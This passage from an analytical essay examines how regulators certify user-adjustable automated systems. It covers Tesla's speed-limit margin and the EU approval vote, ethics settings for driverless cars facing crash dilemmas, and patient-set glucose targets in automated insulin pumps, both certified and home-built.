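The speed margin became one of the main obstacles to approval across the EU. TechCentral.ie's *Tesla’s Christmas wish* cites a letter, obtained by Reuters, in which Sweden's Transport Administration wrote that the system should not be approved unless Tesla removed its ability to exceed speed limits. France raised similar concerns. Germany objected to the speeding and to the name "Full Self-Driving", which it considered misleading. Paul's *Tesla’s FSD Push In Europe Hits Another Snag* reports that Johanna.be, a Belgian advocacy group, tested the system and found that it frequently exceeded the speed limit, sometimes by as much as 50%.

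Tesla reached a compromise with Germany. RDW then approved changes to the system, including the new name, which Tesla adopted in October 2026. The maximum margin fell from 50% to 10%, and the driver's setting now returns to zero every time the driver starts the car. RDW called the changes minor and said it had found no unintended consequences.

A later update made speeding a more deliberate choice by requiring the driver to separately confirm, by scrolling a wheel, any maximum speed above the limit shown on the screen. The speed sign also pulses red while the car is over the limit. UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring* adds that drivers must keep their hands on the wheel above 130 km/h, where such speeds are legal.

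The difference between the old and new margins is large for a pedestrian. Suppose a child steps out 14 metres ahead of a car in a 30 km/h zone, with the same one-second delay and braking rate as in the earlier parked-vans example.

| Setting | Speed | Time to drive 1 km | Distance needed to stop | Speed when it reaches the child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 30 km/h | 120 seconds | 13 metres | Stops in time |
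| 10% margin | 33 km/h | 109 seconds | 15 metres | 15 km/h |
| 50% margin | 45 km/h | 80 seconds | 24 metres | 42 km/h |

Driving 50% over the limit saves the driver 40 seconds per kilometre, but in this example the car hits the child at nearly full speed. Cutting the margin to 10% reduces the saving to 11 seconds and the impact speed by more than half. The car would narrowly miss the child if it kept to the limit, so even the 10% margin causes a collision.

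The margin also applies to the limit the car detects, which may be wrong. If the car misses a 30 km/h sign and uses a limit of 50 km/h, a 10% margin allows 55 km/h, almost twice the legal speed.

### The driver's responsibility and the flow of traffic

Tesla and its supporters can make a reasonable case for the margin. The driver is legally responsible, as in any other car, and ordinary cruise control also lets a driver choose an illegal speed. Keeping to the limit may be dangerous when everyone else is driving faster. If traffic on a motorway with a limit of 100 km/h is moving at 110, a car doing 100 forces others to brake or overtake. A driver who finds this frightening may switch the system off and lose whatever safety it provides.

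The argument from traffic flow justifies less than Tesla originally offered. It applies only when other traffic is speeding. It gives no reason to drive at 45 km/h past a school on an empty street, which the old margin allowed. A setting that matched the speed of other cars up to a fixed ceiling, and kept to the limit on a clear road, would fit the argument much better. Even then, many cars matching the traffic would help keep it above the limit, and a driver who wanted to slow down would face more pressure from the cars behind.

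Legal responsibility is a weaker defence than it seems, because it mainly decides who answers for a crash. Fining the driver does not heal the leg of a child who had no say in the setting. Responsibility can prevent harm if it makes drivers more careful, but a margin that stays on between trips works against this. A driver could choose 50% on a motorway in March and still be using it outside a school in May without reconsidering it. The reset and the separate confirmation address this directly and may matter as much as the lower maximum.

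It is also harder to say who is responsible when nobody is driving. In October 2026 NHTSA (2026) opened a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis, which do not rely on a supervising driver, exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The agency has not yet decided whether the allegation warrants a full investigation.

Tesla's system reads the speed limit and then drives a set percentage above it, whereas cruise control holds whatever speed the driver has chosen. The comparison between them is still partly fair, since no authority bans a car merely because its driver could speed in it. But an authority that approves Tesla's function approves a machine designed to break the limit routinely, while the police fine other drivers for doing the same, which seems to give those drivers little reason to keep taking the limit seriously.

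If a speed limit is a minimum safety norm, it most naturally supports Sweden's position that the user may choose any speed up to the limit but not above it. The rolling-stop recall followed the same principle, since Tesla removed the function instead of lowering its top speed from 5.6 miles per hour to 3. The 10% margin is easier to defend as a political settlement, or as an allowance for traffic that already exceeds the limit, than as a choice drivers are entitled to make at other people's risk.

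### The vote in Brussels

By early December 2026 the EU had not voted on the Dutch request. The Technical Committee for Motor Vehicles, where experts from the 27 member states decide such requests, discussed the system in June and October. Ecomento's *EU verschiebt Beratungen über Zulassung von Teslas Fahrassistenzsystem* (2026) reports that the committee then moved its next meeting from 1 to 15 December. The agenda sets aside 30 minutes for the request, "with possible vote", so the committee could postpone the decision again.

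Approval needs at least 15 countries with 65% of the EU's population. Twelve countries already allow the system, but they contain only 28.6% of the population, according to Tesla Mag's *« Avec possibilité de vote »* (2026). Germany, which supports a quick European approval, would bring the total to 47.1%. France has said it won't authorise the system as it stands. If Germany and all twelve vote in favour but France doesn't, Tesla would still need the support of countries with nearly half of the remaining population.

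The committee's decision will also affect drivers who already have the system. TechCentral.ie, citing the Danish road authority, reports that if the committee rejects the request, the Dutch approval will lapse after six months and the other countries will have to withdraw the approvals they based on it.

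## Crash decisions set by law or by the owner

A speed margin shifts a little risk onto strangers on every trip, but philosophers and lawyers have paid more attention to the much rarer case where someone is likely to die whichever way a driverless car steers. Some would let the owner decide in advance what the car should do, through a personal ethics setting. Others want a mandatory ethics setting, a single rule that the state imposes on every car.

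### The argument from autonomy

Jason Millar, who taught robot ethics at Carleton University, argued in Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014) that the owner should decide how a car acts in a crash. In his "tunnel problem", a car is approaching a narrow tunnel on a mountain road when a child trips and falls in the car's path. The car can either hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger.

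Millar thinks this problem has no correct answer, so any answer a designer chooses for every car is arbitrary. It is also an end-of-life decision for the person in the car. Medicine leaves such decisions to patients, who may refuse chemotherapy or resuscitation, and doctors who impose their own answer are being paternalistic. Millar thinks that knowing how to build the car gives designers no authority over its owner's moral choices. A very old driver might always choose to hit the wall to spare a child, and an animal lover might do so even for a deer. Millar accepts that designers can't ask about everything and would have them consult owners only on choices that are serious enough.

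The comparison with medicine supports letting owners risk only their own lives, as a patient does when she refuses chemotherapy. Respect for autonomy is a good reason to let the old driver choose to hit the wall, but it doesn't give another owner the right to have the car hit the child. Even choosing the wall is hard to justify if the driver has a passenger who never agreed to it.

### The ethical knob

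Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, describe a knob with three positions. In the altruistic position, the car sacrifices its occupants to save others, and in the egoistic position, it sacrifices others to save its occupants. In the impartial position, it counts every life equally and would normally take the course that kills the fewest people. If the occupants are in no danger, the knob has no effect and the car minimises deaths.

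Part of their reason is legal. Many legal systems excuse people who harm others to escape a danger to their own lives, a defence known as the state of necessity. A driver who stays on course to save herself may escape punishment even if several pedestrians die. The defence probably wouldn't cover a programmer who made the same choice for her, because the programmer is in no danger. If the passenger sets the knob, the person at risk is making the choice, so the defence might apply. She could still owe compensation, and insurers would probably charge more for the egoistic position.

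A weakness of this argument is that the defence usually requires a present danger, and an owner who turns the knob in her garage is no more in danger than the programmer. Contissa and colleagues already accept that choosing in advance removes the legal distinction between steering into someone and failing to steer away, and a court might decide that it removes this defence too.

Real crashes also involve probabilities, so the paper proposes a second version of the knob that turns continuously. The owner gives her own life a weight *x* between 0 and 1, and a third party's life gets the rest, 1 − *x*. Suppose swerving would kill her with probability *p*, and staying on course would kill a pedestrian with probability *q*. The car swerves if

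*x* · *p* < (1 − *x*) · *q*.

With *x* at 0.6, *p* at 0.5 and *q* at 0.9, the two sides are 0.30 and 0.36, so the car swerves. If *q* falls to 0.7, the right-hand side becomes 0.28 and the car stays on course, although that is more likely to kill someone. Dividing one risk by the other shows how much the setting demands of the pedestrian:

| Weight on the owner's life | The car swerves only if her risk is below |
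|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% of the pedestrian's risk |
| 0.6 | 67% |
| 0.95 | 5.3% |
| 0.99 | 1.0% |

With the knob set to 0.99, the car would take an action certain to kill a pedestrian to spare its owner a 2% chance of dying. Contissa and colleagues doubt that such extreme settings would be legal. They want legislation or the courts to limit how selfish a setting an owner can choose, and they would hold the manufacturer liable for a knob that allows an illegal choice. Their proposal therefore also needs a minimum safety norm, and owners can choose only among settings that satisfy it.

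### One setting for everyone

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in 2017 that a mandatory setting is in everyone's interest, even selfish people's. Pan (2022) presents their example in *Autonomous cars*, a set of slides on their paper. One car carries two people and another carries one, and each person is equally likely to be in any seat. A crash is about to kill everyone in one of the cars. If both cars minimise deaths, the person travelling alone dies. If both protect their own occupants, and each car is equally likely to control the outcome, the expected number of deaths rises to 1.5, and each person's chance of dying rises from one in three to one in two.

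Gogoll and Müller see this as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which everyone does better by being selfish, whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The example can be extended to show why. Suppose one of the three, Johanna, can choose the setting of whichever car she is in. Her chance of dying in the crash is then:

| | Others minimise deaths | Others protect themselves |
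|---|---|---|
| Johanna minimises deaths | 33% | 67% |
| Johanna protects herself | 17% | 50% |

If only Johanna is selfish, she dies only when she is alone and the other car controls the outcome, which has a probability of 1/3 × 1/2, or 17%. Being selfish lowers her risk by 17 percentage points whether or not the others are selfish. The other two can reason the same way, so all three end up with a 50% risk instead of the 33% they would face if none were selfish. Gogoll and Müller conclude that the state should impose one rule, which Bracanović, in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, quotes as "Minimize the harm for all people affected!"

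The case for the mandatory rule depends heavily on the premise that people are equally likely to be in any seat. If Johanna always drives alone, she dies in every crash of this kind under the mandatory rule, but in only half of them under selfish settings. Most drivers are in her position, since *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) puts average car occupancy well below 1.5. When two solo drivers meet in such a crash, each has a 50% risk of dying under either rule. A habitual solo driver therefore gains nothing from the mandatory rule in crashes between cars and sometimes loses. People who mostly walk gain much more, because they have no setting of their own.

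Gogoll and Müller can reply that their argument is contractarian, meaning that it is about which rule people could reasonably agree to. If nobody knew in advance which seat they would occupy, the mandatory rule would be the better choice. This is a good argument that the rule is fair, but it doesn't show that owners who know their own habits would vote for it.

A mandatory rule must also define impartiality. Contissa and colleagues imagine a car that has a 90% chance of killing one pedestrian if it stays on course and a 60% chance of killing each of three passers-by if it swerves. Staying on course minimises expected deaths, at 0.9 against 1.8. A rule based on philosopher John Rawls's work, which protects whoever faces the worst outcome, would make the car swerve, because 60% is lower than 90%. Contissa and colleagues find this implausible, because someone who didn't know which of the four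 people she was would face a 45% risk of death if the car swerved and a 22.5% risk if it didn't. They are probably right, but a government that required cars to stay on course would have to defend that choice to the pedestrian's family.

Bracanović rejects both kinds of setting. He argues that a selfish setting treats other people merely as means to the owner's survival, and that a mandatory one does the same on behalf of the majority. A hospital could save five patients by killing one healthy visitor for his organs, but people would then become afraid of hospitals. Bracanović would therefore give cars no rule for choosing one life over another. Such a car still has to do something, perhaps brake in its lane, and it may hit whoever is in front of it, but nobody has selected that person to die.

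### What people approve of and what they would buy

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015), published in *Science* in 2016, has become the best-known evidence in this debate. It reports six online surveys that asked US residents how they felt about such rules. Each participant received 25 cents. The researchers excluded people who failed a simple question about the scene they had just considered, typically about 10% of the sample.

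| Survey | Participants | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | 76% thought it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians |
| 2 | 451 | Only 23% approved of the sacrifice if it saved one pedestrian, but approval rose with the number saved |
| 3 | 259 | With a family member aboard, the median likelihood of buying was 19 out of 100 for a car that minimises casualties and 50 for one that protects its passengers |
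| 4 | 267 | Out of 100 points, a car that sacrifices its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 for morality, 50 as a car for others and 33 as a car to buy |
| 5 | 376 | Average support for legally enforcing the sacrifice stayed below the midpoint in every scenario |
| 6 | 393 | The median likelihood of buying was 21 if the government required the sacrifice and 59 if it didn't |

People approved of cars that sacrifice their occupants and were happy for others to have them, but were less willing to buy one themselves. This fits the prisoner's dilemma well. The sixth survey is more awkward for Gogoll and Müller, because most people disliked the solution it described, which is close to the one Gogoll and Müller recommend.

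Bonnefon and colleagues warn that a mandatory rule could lead to more deaths if it puts buyers off. Suppose driverless cars would cut a city's road deaths from 100 a year to 20, and a mandatory setting would save one more person a year. If the rule delayed the switch to driverless cars by one year, 80 more people would die, and the setting would take 80 years to save as many. But the warning assumes that people would act on their answers. Bonnefon and colleagues acknowledge that the answers reflect opinion at the beginning of a new issue and may not last.

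The result also varies with who is in the car. According to *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars*, participants who imagined themselves alone slightly preferred to buy the car that minimises casualties. Since most cars carry one person, resistance to such cars may be weaker than the family scenarios suggest. But Bracanović cites a poll in which 64% said they would sacrifice a child to save themselves. A later experiment, *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (2017), put people in a virtual car and found that most of their choices were consistent with minimising harm. This supports the finding about moral judgement, although the participants had nothing to lose in a simulator.

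### The Moral Machine and its critics

The Moral Machine, a website that Awad and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2018, asked people around the world to choose whom a driverless car should spare. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, reports that the site collected 40 million responses in ten languages from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences included saving more people and saving the young.

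Countries fell into three broad groups. The Western group included North America and many European countries, the Eastern group included many countries in the Far East, and the Southern group included Latin America and countries with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern group and stronger in the Southern group. Too few people took part in Africa for a separate African group to emerge. If governments followed these preferences, a car might have to change whom it spares when it crosses a border.

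The website forced people to choose a victim. In 2020, Bigman and Gray published a smaller study, with fewer than 1,000 participants, that let people choose to treat both sides equally. According to Hölzer, with that option the share who would save the person of higher social status fell from 79.7% to 12.7%, and 61.1% chose equal treatment for people of different ages. However, 53.1% still preferred to spare people who were obeying the traffic rules.

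It is less clear what happened to the preference for saving more lives. A 2025 book by Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair reports that 81.6% kept this preference and 17.9% chose equality. Hölzer checked the study's supplementary material and thinks the two figures are swapped in the book. If he is right, even the most popular answer depends heavily on which options researchers offer. The equality option is also ambiguous here. It could mean ignoring the numbers, or counting each life once, which favours the larger group.

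Other objections concern the scenes. Participants knew exactly who would die, but a car would have only estimates. Hölzer adds that current systems can't reliably detect age, gender or social status, and can't always count the people in front of them. Jean-François Bonnefon, who worked on both projects, has said that the Moral Machine included social status to show the limits of using such experiments for policy. The surveys can help predict which rules will cause outrage, but they don't show that a popular rule is right.

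### What the law forbids

Germany dealt with the question first, in 2017, when a government-appointed ethics commission published 20 rules for automated driving. According to the blog econlife's summary, one rule bars cars from distinguishing the old from the young or the disabled from the healthy. The commission also opposed offsetting lives against one another, and Bracanović quotes its view that it is impermissible "to sacrifice one person in order to save several others". But it accepted that programming cars to reduce the number of injuries in general might be justified. Such programming can lower everyone's risk before anyone knows who will be in a crash, which is easier to defend than choosing a victim during one.

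Like Millar, the commission worried about paternalism, but its concern was with the state. It thought a government that prescribed a "correct" ethical course would be very paternalistic.

The German act of 2021 turned some of this into law. Hölzer lists its three requirements for a car's accident-avoidance system. The system must be designed to avoid and reduce harm. If it can't avoid all harm, it must give human life the highest priority. If human lives are at risk whatever it does, it must not weight them by personal characteristics. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, refers to the act's "(non-)regulation" of moral dilemmas, which seems fair, since the three requirements leave open whether a car may swerve towards one person to save five. The duty to reduce harm suggests that it may, though the commission's report suggests otherwise.

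The EU has a similar ban. Where a risk to human life is unavoidable, the 2022 text of Annex II to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* bars the driving system from providing for "any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics of humans". Protection of people outside the vehicle also "shall not be subordinated to the protection of human life inside".

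On a plain reading, the second clause rules out the egoistic half of the ethical knob. It permits the impartial position and doesn't forbid the altruistic one. This is close to the argument from autonomy, under which an owner may accept extra risk herself but may not impose it on others. However, the regulation covers vehicles that work in predefined areas or on fixed routes, and cars that park themselves, and many of these will belong to transport companies. If a company chose the altruistic position for its shuttles, it would be imposing the extra risk of death on its passengers.

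Under the regulation, the system should also take account of the vulnerability of the road users involved. This is compatible with the ban if vulnerability means being on foot or on a bicycle, which describes a person's situation in traffic. It is harder to reconcile with the ban for a wheelchair user or a small child, whose vulnerability is partly a personal characteristic. A sensible interpretation would let the car slow down earlier near a child but not steer towards an adult to spare the child.

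It is less clear whether the 2026 UN regulation contains an equivalent ban. Its benchmark of a competent and careful driver doesn't supply one, because careful drivers could disagree about whom to spare. An older UN regulation, No. 157 on automated lane keeping, instead limits when a car may swerve. According to Hölzer, the swerve must be at least as safe as braking for the occupants and other road users. It must not cause a collision with anyone in the car's new path, or force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably hard.

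These conditions would settle some of the philosophers' cases without comparing the value of lives. A car could not swerve into one passer-by to save several pedestrians, because it would cause a new collision. In the tunnel case, if the first condition protects occupants and others separately, the car could not swerve into the wall. It would have to brake and might still hit the child. A rule can therefore favour the person in the car without ranking one life above another.

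### Braking and everyday risk

Hölzer, who works for Mercedes-Benz but wrote the article as a doctoral student, wants braking to be the default response to an imminent crash. Swerving can put a car in the path of someone it hasn't detected, and leaving the road adds the risk of rolling over. He also thinks that dilemmas on the road would mostly result from someone breaking the law, and that it would be wrong to sacrifice law-abiding people to save those who caused the danger.

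Braking may also prevent many apparent dilemmas. In the earlier example of a child stepping out 20 metres ahead of a car at 50 km/h, a driver with a one-second reaction time needed 28 metres to stop. A system that reacted in 0.2 seconds and braked equally hard would stop in about 17 metres, so it wouldn't have to choose whom to hit. Braking won't always be enough, and a car that could easily steer into an empty lane shouldn't have to hit someone. UN Regulation No. 157 would allow the car to change lanes if it could establish that the lane was clear.

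Such crashes are rare, but fairness still matters because cars constantly distribute risk through their speed and the distance they keep. Suppose a fleet overtakes cyclists a billion times a year. If the cars stay in the middle of the lane, 100 cyclists die. If they leave more room, only 50 cyclists die, but 20 car occupants die in collisions with oncoming traffic. Leaving more room saves 30 lives overall, but an owner who valued her own life three times as highly as a cyclist's would want her car to stay in the middle, because 20 deaths weighted by three outweigh the 50 cyclists saved. She wouldn't notice on any single trip that she had made a choice about anyone's life.

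The EU regulation contains a conflict of this kind, between the safety of standing passengers and that of pedestrians. In normal driving, vehicles that carry standing passengers must not accelerate or brake at more than 2.4 metres per second squared, because the passengers could fall. At that limit, a shuttle travelling at 30 km/h needs about 14 metres to brake to a stop. At 7 metres per second squared, it would need only 5 metres. The regulation allows harder braking in an emergency, but the shuttle's software must still determine whether a pedestrian near the kerb is enough of an emergency to risk making a standing passenger fall. Driving more slowly would protect both people, but the journey would take longer.

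The clause that people outside the vehicle must count as much as those inside appears in the rules for emergencies but not in those for normal driving, which require safe speeds, appropriate distances and the highest priority for human life. An assessor who checked only emergency behaviour could miss that a car routinely passes too close to cyclists.

A car can also treat people unequally without anyone intending it. Hölzer points out that sensors have more trouble detecting children because they are smaller, and that training data may contain too few examples of some groups. A car could therefore brake later for a child than for an adult even though its software contains no rule about age. To find and correct this, engineers have to label people by characteristics such as size or skin tone and compare the results. The ban on weighing people by personal characteristics should therefore not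 stop manufacturers from recording those characteristics in tests.

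## Insulin pumps that adjust themselves to the patient's target

The person wearing an insulin pump that adjusts its own doses bears nearly all the risk of its errors. The case for letting users choose how the machine behaves is therefore stronger for these pumps than for cars.

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to supply it themselves. Too little insulin can cause ketoacidosis, a buildup of acids in the blood, and too much can be lethal. According to *Transformations in Diabetes Care*, even patients with a modern sensor and pump have to make dozens of potentially life-and-death treatment decisions every day. Automated insulin delivery lets software make some of these decisions.

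### From sensor to dose

In an automated insulin system, a sensor under the skin measures glucose, a controller calculates how much insulin to deliver, and a pump delivers it through a small tube. The controller is software on the pump or a phone. Tidepool Loop, a phone app developed by the non-profit Tidepool, is one such controller. Tidepool describes the app's method in its application to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which Innolitics republishes on its website.

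Every five minutes the app can take a new reading and predict the user's glucose over the next six hours, roughly as long as a dose of insulin acts. It bases the prediction on recent readings, the insulin already delivered, and any food or exercise the user has entered. It compares the prediction with the user's target range, then increases, reduces or suspends the pump's background flow of insulin.

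The prediction matters because a pump cannot take back insulin it has delivered. Suppose a woman has a target range of 100 to 115 milligrams of glucose per decilitre of blood (mg/dL), and her glucose at noon is 160. From that reading alone, she seems to need more insulin. But she took a large dose at eleven, and the app predicts that her glucose will drop to 70 by two o'clock. The app suspends insulin if the current reading or any predicted value is below her "glucose safety limit", which she has set to 75, so it stops insulin at noon even though her glucose is still above her target range.

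Patients still have to enter the carbohydrates in a meal to get a mealtime dose. Tidepool Loop gives an extra dose to correct high glucose only if the user confirms it. Control-IQ, a controller from Tandem Diabetes Care, gives these correction doses automatically but predicts glucose only 30 minutes ahead.

### What the FDA certifies

In December 2019 the FDA authorised Control-IQ and created a new class of device for it, the interoperable automated glycaemic controller. The minimum safety norms for the class, known as special controls, appear in FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022). They cover these risks, among others:

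| Risk | What the manufacturer must provide |
|---|---|
| The controller gives the wrong dose | Clinical data that represent the intended patients and situations |
| The user makes a mistake | A study showing that intended users can operate it safely, and a training plan |
| The sensor or pump loses contact | Tests showing that treatment stays safe during and after the interruption |
| Another device is unreliable | A design that normally accepts readings only from cleared sensors and commands only cleared pumps |
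| Nobody can trace a fault | A stored record of commands, malfunctions, alarms and connections |
| Children respond differently | Evidence that children can use it safely, or a label saying that they should not |

A later product can get clearance by meeting these controls and showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. Tidepool compared its app with Control-IQ. It also ran more than 2,900 automated software tests and had 51 trained participants use the app in simulated conditions.

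The special controls require clinical performance that is "appropriate, as determined by FDA", but set no maximum rate of dangerously low glucose. The decision therefore depends on the reviewers' judgement, as it does under the UN regulation on driverless cars. However, FDA's reviewers have better evidence. A trial with a hundred patients can show within months whether a controller keeps glucose in range more of the time, while a driverless fleet may need to drive hundreds of millions of miles to show that it causes fewer deaths.

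Clearance doesn't guarantee correct doses. When the FDA authorised the first controller, it warned that wrong calculations and delayed insulin could still occur, as MobiHealthNews reported.

### What the patient may set

With Tidepool Loop, a healthcare provider chooses the initial settings, including the largest permitted dose, and the patient can then adjust her target within fixed limits. Other products allow less choice:

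| Controller | Everyday target (mg/dL) | Target for exercise (mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|
| Control-IQ | Fixed at 112.5–160 | Fixed at 140–160 |
| Omnipod 5 | A value from 100 to 150 | 150 |
| Tidepool Loop | A range within 87–180 | A range within 85–250 |

The Control-IQ figures come from a January 2023 summary of Tidepool's application, and Tandem may have changed them since. Omnipod 5's everyday target comes from a December 2025 clearance on Innolitics, and its exercise target comes from an earlier clearance. All three products raise the target for exercise, when insulin tends to have a stronger effect.

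A higher target gives more protection against low glucose but leaves the patient with high glucose more often. Someone who lives alone and fears collapsing at night might want 140 to 150 mg/dL overnight, while someone more worried about long-term damage might prefer 90 to 100. Tidepool Loop accepts both and lets users set up to 48 ranges across the day. It warns them about targets outside 100 to 115 but rejects only those below 87 or above 180.

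Patients seem to have less say over alarms than over their glucose target. Omnipod 5's clearance lists alerts for low glucose and for maximum insulin delivery, but describes only the glucose target as customisable. This is reasonable, because the system relies on alarms to get the patient's attention when it can't manage by itself. Tidepool says people who cannot notice alarms should not use its app.

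An authority certifying a range of targets needs evidence from more than one setting. In *First Outpatient Evaluation of a Tubeless Automated Insulin Delivery System*, 36 children and adults used Omnipod 5 for three days at each of three targets, then chose their own targets for five days. During those five days, the children's glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dL 64.9% of the time, up from 51.0% with their usual treatment. The researchers reported no serious adverse events caused by the device, but the participants' combined use was only about 1.4 years, far too little to rule out rare harm.

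Omnipod 5's lowest permitted glucose target used to be 110 mg/dL. Its manufacturer, Insulet, persuaded the FDA to accept 100 by running a trial on simulated patients. Their results at 100 were no worse, within a set margin, than those of real users at 110. This evidence seems adequate for a small extension to a product with many real users, but it would be weak for a new controller, because simulated patients make only the mistakes that programmers include in the simulation.

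Nobody could test every combination of 48 ranges a day. Tidepool Loop's safety limit reduces the need for such testing because it applies whatever target the user chooses. But the user can also set this limit anywhere between 67 and 110 mg/dL. If it is set to 67, the pump would not suspend insulin when it predicts a glucose level of 68, although trials usually count anything under 70 as too low.

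### Patients who built their own systems

Before companies sold automated systems, Dana Lewis, an American with type 1 diabetes, and her partner developed an algorithm that linked an older pump to a glucose sensor. They published the code in 2015, according to The Hospitalist (2022), and other patients began building their own versions under the slogan "We are not waiting". *Examining the Emotional and Physical Health Impact* estimates that more than 10,000 people have used such systems. It says these systems differ from commercial ones in customisation and choice of device, among other things, and that regulation limits what licensed systems can do.

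On 17 May 2019 the FDA (2019) warned patients against unauthorised systems after one patient accidentally overdosed on insulin and needed medical attention. According to 24x7, the patient had an authorised sensor, but unauthorised software converted its signal into a glucose value and sent that value to an unauthorised dosing system. The FDA acknowledged that patients might build their own systems because of cost or personal preference, and said it wanted to authorise more devices that patients could tailor. The diabetes charity JDRF replied that "one size does not fit all" and that a growing number of people had benefited from home-built systems.

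One overdose is weak evidence of how often home-built systems fail, but it shows that a combination of devices can be dangerous even if one of them works well alone. Seven months later, the FDA introduced special controls that address this risk by normally requiring controllers to use only cleared sensors.

*Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes* (Burnside, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) reports the first randomised trial of a home-built design, known as CREATE. The trial assigned 44 people to an open-source system and 53 to a pump and sensor without automatic dosing. Of the 97 participants, 48 were children aged 7 to 15. The main measure was the share of time that glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL in the last two weeks of the 24-week trial.

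| | At the start | At 24 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source system | 61.2% | 71.2% |
| Pump and sensor only | 57.7% | 54.5% |

After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9.2 to 18.8), or more than three hours a day. Nobody in either group had ketoacidosis or severe hypoglycaemia, meaning glucose so low that the person needs help. Two people left the open-source group because of connection problems.

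This is strong evidence that the open-source system controlled glucose better than a pump without automation. It does not show that a home-built system is as good as a certified automated one, because the trial didn't compare them. The trial was also too small to rule out rare harm. The open-source group's combined use of the system came to about 20 years, so the trial could easily have missed a severe event that happened to each user once every 20 years on average. Participants may also have had more help than ordinary users get. *What training and support do people need* warns that clinics are unlikely to match the support that trials of automated systems have typically provided.

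In September 2026, Hejla, Hawke and colleagues published *Open-source automated insulin delivery shows comparable glycemic outcomes*, which compared the records of 198 young people in British Columbia, 143 with open-source systems and 55 with a commercial Tandem system. They found no significant difference in time in range over 18 months, and one case of severe hypoglycaemia in each group. They call the open-source systems safe and non-inferior, but patients were not randomly assigned, and only 63 had time-in-range data at 18 months. A clinic built and supported the open-source systems, so the results may not apply to someone who builds one alone. American and European diabetes associations now advise professionals to support patients who choose such systems.

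### A home-built algorithm gets a certificate

Tidepool took over the code of one home-built system, Loop, in 2018. It added mandatory in-app training and limits on the settings, applied to the FDA at the end of 2020 and received clearance on 23 January 2023. The clearance also covered a procedure for connecting new sensors and pumps. Howard Look, then Tidepool's chief executive, told T1D Exchange that the company would not need to apply again for each device if it followed the agreed steps.

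The main clinical evidence came from 872 people who were already using home-built Loop or about to start. Only 175 matched the new app's intended users, who had to be at least six years old, use one of two approved types of insulin and keep their settings within the new limits at least 90% of the time. Among these 175, average time in range rose from 62% to 70%. Severe hypoglycaemia fell from 192 events per 100 person-years in the three months before they started using Loop to 42 in the six months after.

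The improvement in time in range fits the CREATE results. The fall in severe hypoglycaemia is harder to interpret, because the study had no control group and people may be more likely to try a new system after a few bad months. The study also doesn't clearly show that the new limits made Loop safer. New users as a whole, including those with settings outside the limits, had only 23 severe events per 100 person-years. The two groups differed in other ways and the numbers were small, so this doesn't show that the limits caused harm either.

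*Fully closed-loop systems*, a 2026 review, describes the clearance as encouraging support for the rigour and safety of open-source approaches. The clearance supports the algorithm but covers only Tidepool's version, with its limits, training and approved devices, so a patient who installs the original code still has an uncertified system.

Most patients had to wait longer for a product they could use. The twiist pump, which runs a controller based on Tidepool Loop, was cleared for people aged six and over in March 2024. It became available across the United States only in March 2026, according to Sequel Med Tech's *Sequel Brings twiist™ Nationwide, Redefining Automated Insulin Delivery Category with Industry-First Innovation* (2026). Its permitted target range is still 87 to 180 mg/dL. In December 2026 the company announced that the pump would soon work with the Dexcom G7, another popular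 sensor.

### When a certified system does not fit

Tidepool Loop shows that a certificate can cover a range of settings instead of one fixed behaviour. The FDA had to decide whether the controller was acceptably safe across the permitted range of targets, not whether 95 or 140 mg/dL was right for everyone. Patients could then choose a target within that range. Tesla's speed margin was also a range, but its upper end put other people at risk.

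The history of home-built systems also suggests that patients may reject a certified system that doesn't suit them. People who kept building their own after companies began to sell automated systems are better evidence of this than the earliest builders, who had no commercial system to reject, although price may have put some of them off. An authority that permits only a narrow range of targets may therefore make certified devices safer while driving some patients to uncertified ones. Suppose a narrow range prevents 10 severe events a year among 10,000 certified users, but 500 of them switch to home-built systems and have a total of 20 extra severe events a year as a result. The narrow range would then cause more severe events than it prevents.

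This does not mean that regulators should permit whatever patients want. In that example, if only 100 people switched and had 4 extra events, the narrow range would still be worth having. Regulators would need to know how many people switch and what happens to them, which is hard to find out because home-built systems have no manufacturer that must report injuries.

### Children, carers and hidden faults

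The argument for letting users choose their target is strongest for an adult who understands the risk. It is weaker for a six-year-old, who lives with the consequences of a target set by a parent. This is why, under the special controls, a controller is considered unsuitable for children unless there is evidence that they can use it safely. As a result, Omnipod 5 is cleared from age two and Tidepool Loop from age six. Such evidence can be collected even for very young children. *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* describes a trial with 102 children aged two to five in which Control-IQ increased time in range by 12.4 percentage points compared with standard care.

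Averages can also hide problems in one age group. In Tidepool's data, severe hypoglycaemia became less common overall but rose from 42 to 89 events per 100 person-years among users aged 14 to 17. This group had only 19 users, with two events before and five after, so the increase may be chance. It is still a reason to collect more data on teenagers before assuming they benefit as much as adults.

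A carer such as a grandparent or teacher may also have to manage a system that someone else set up. If a small child gets insulin for a whole sandwich and eats half, the controller's forecast will include glucose from the uneaten half. Tidepool Loop lets a carer correct the entry afterwards, but the carer has to know to do so.

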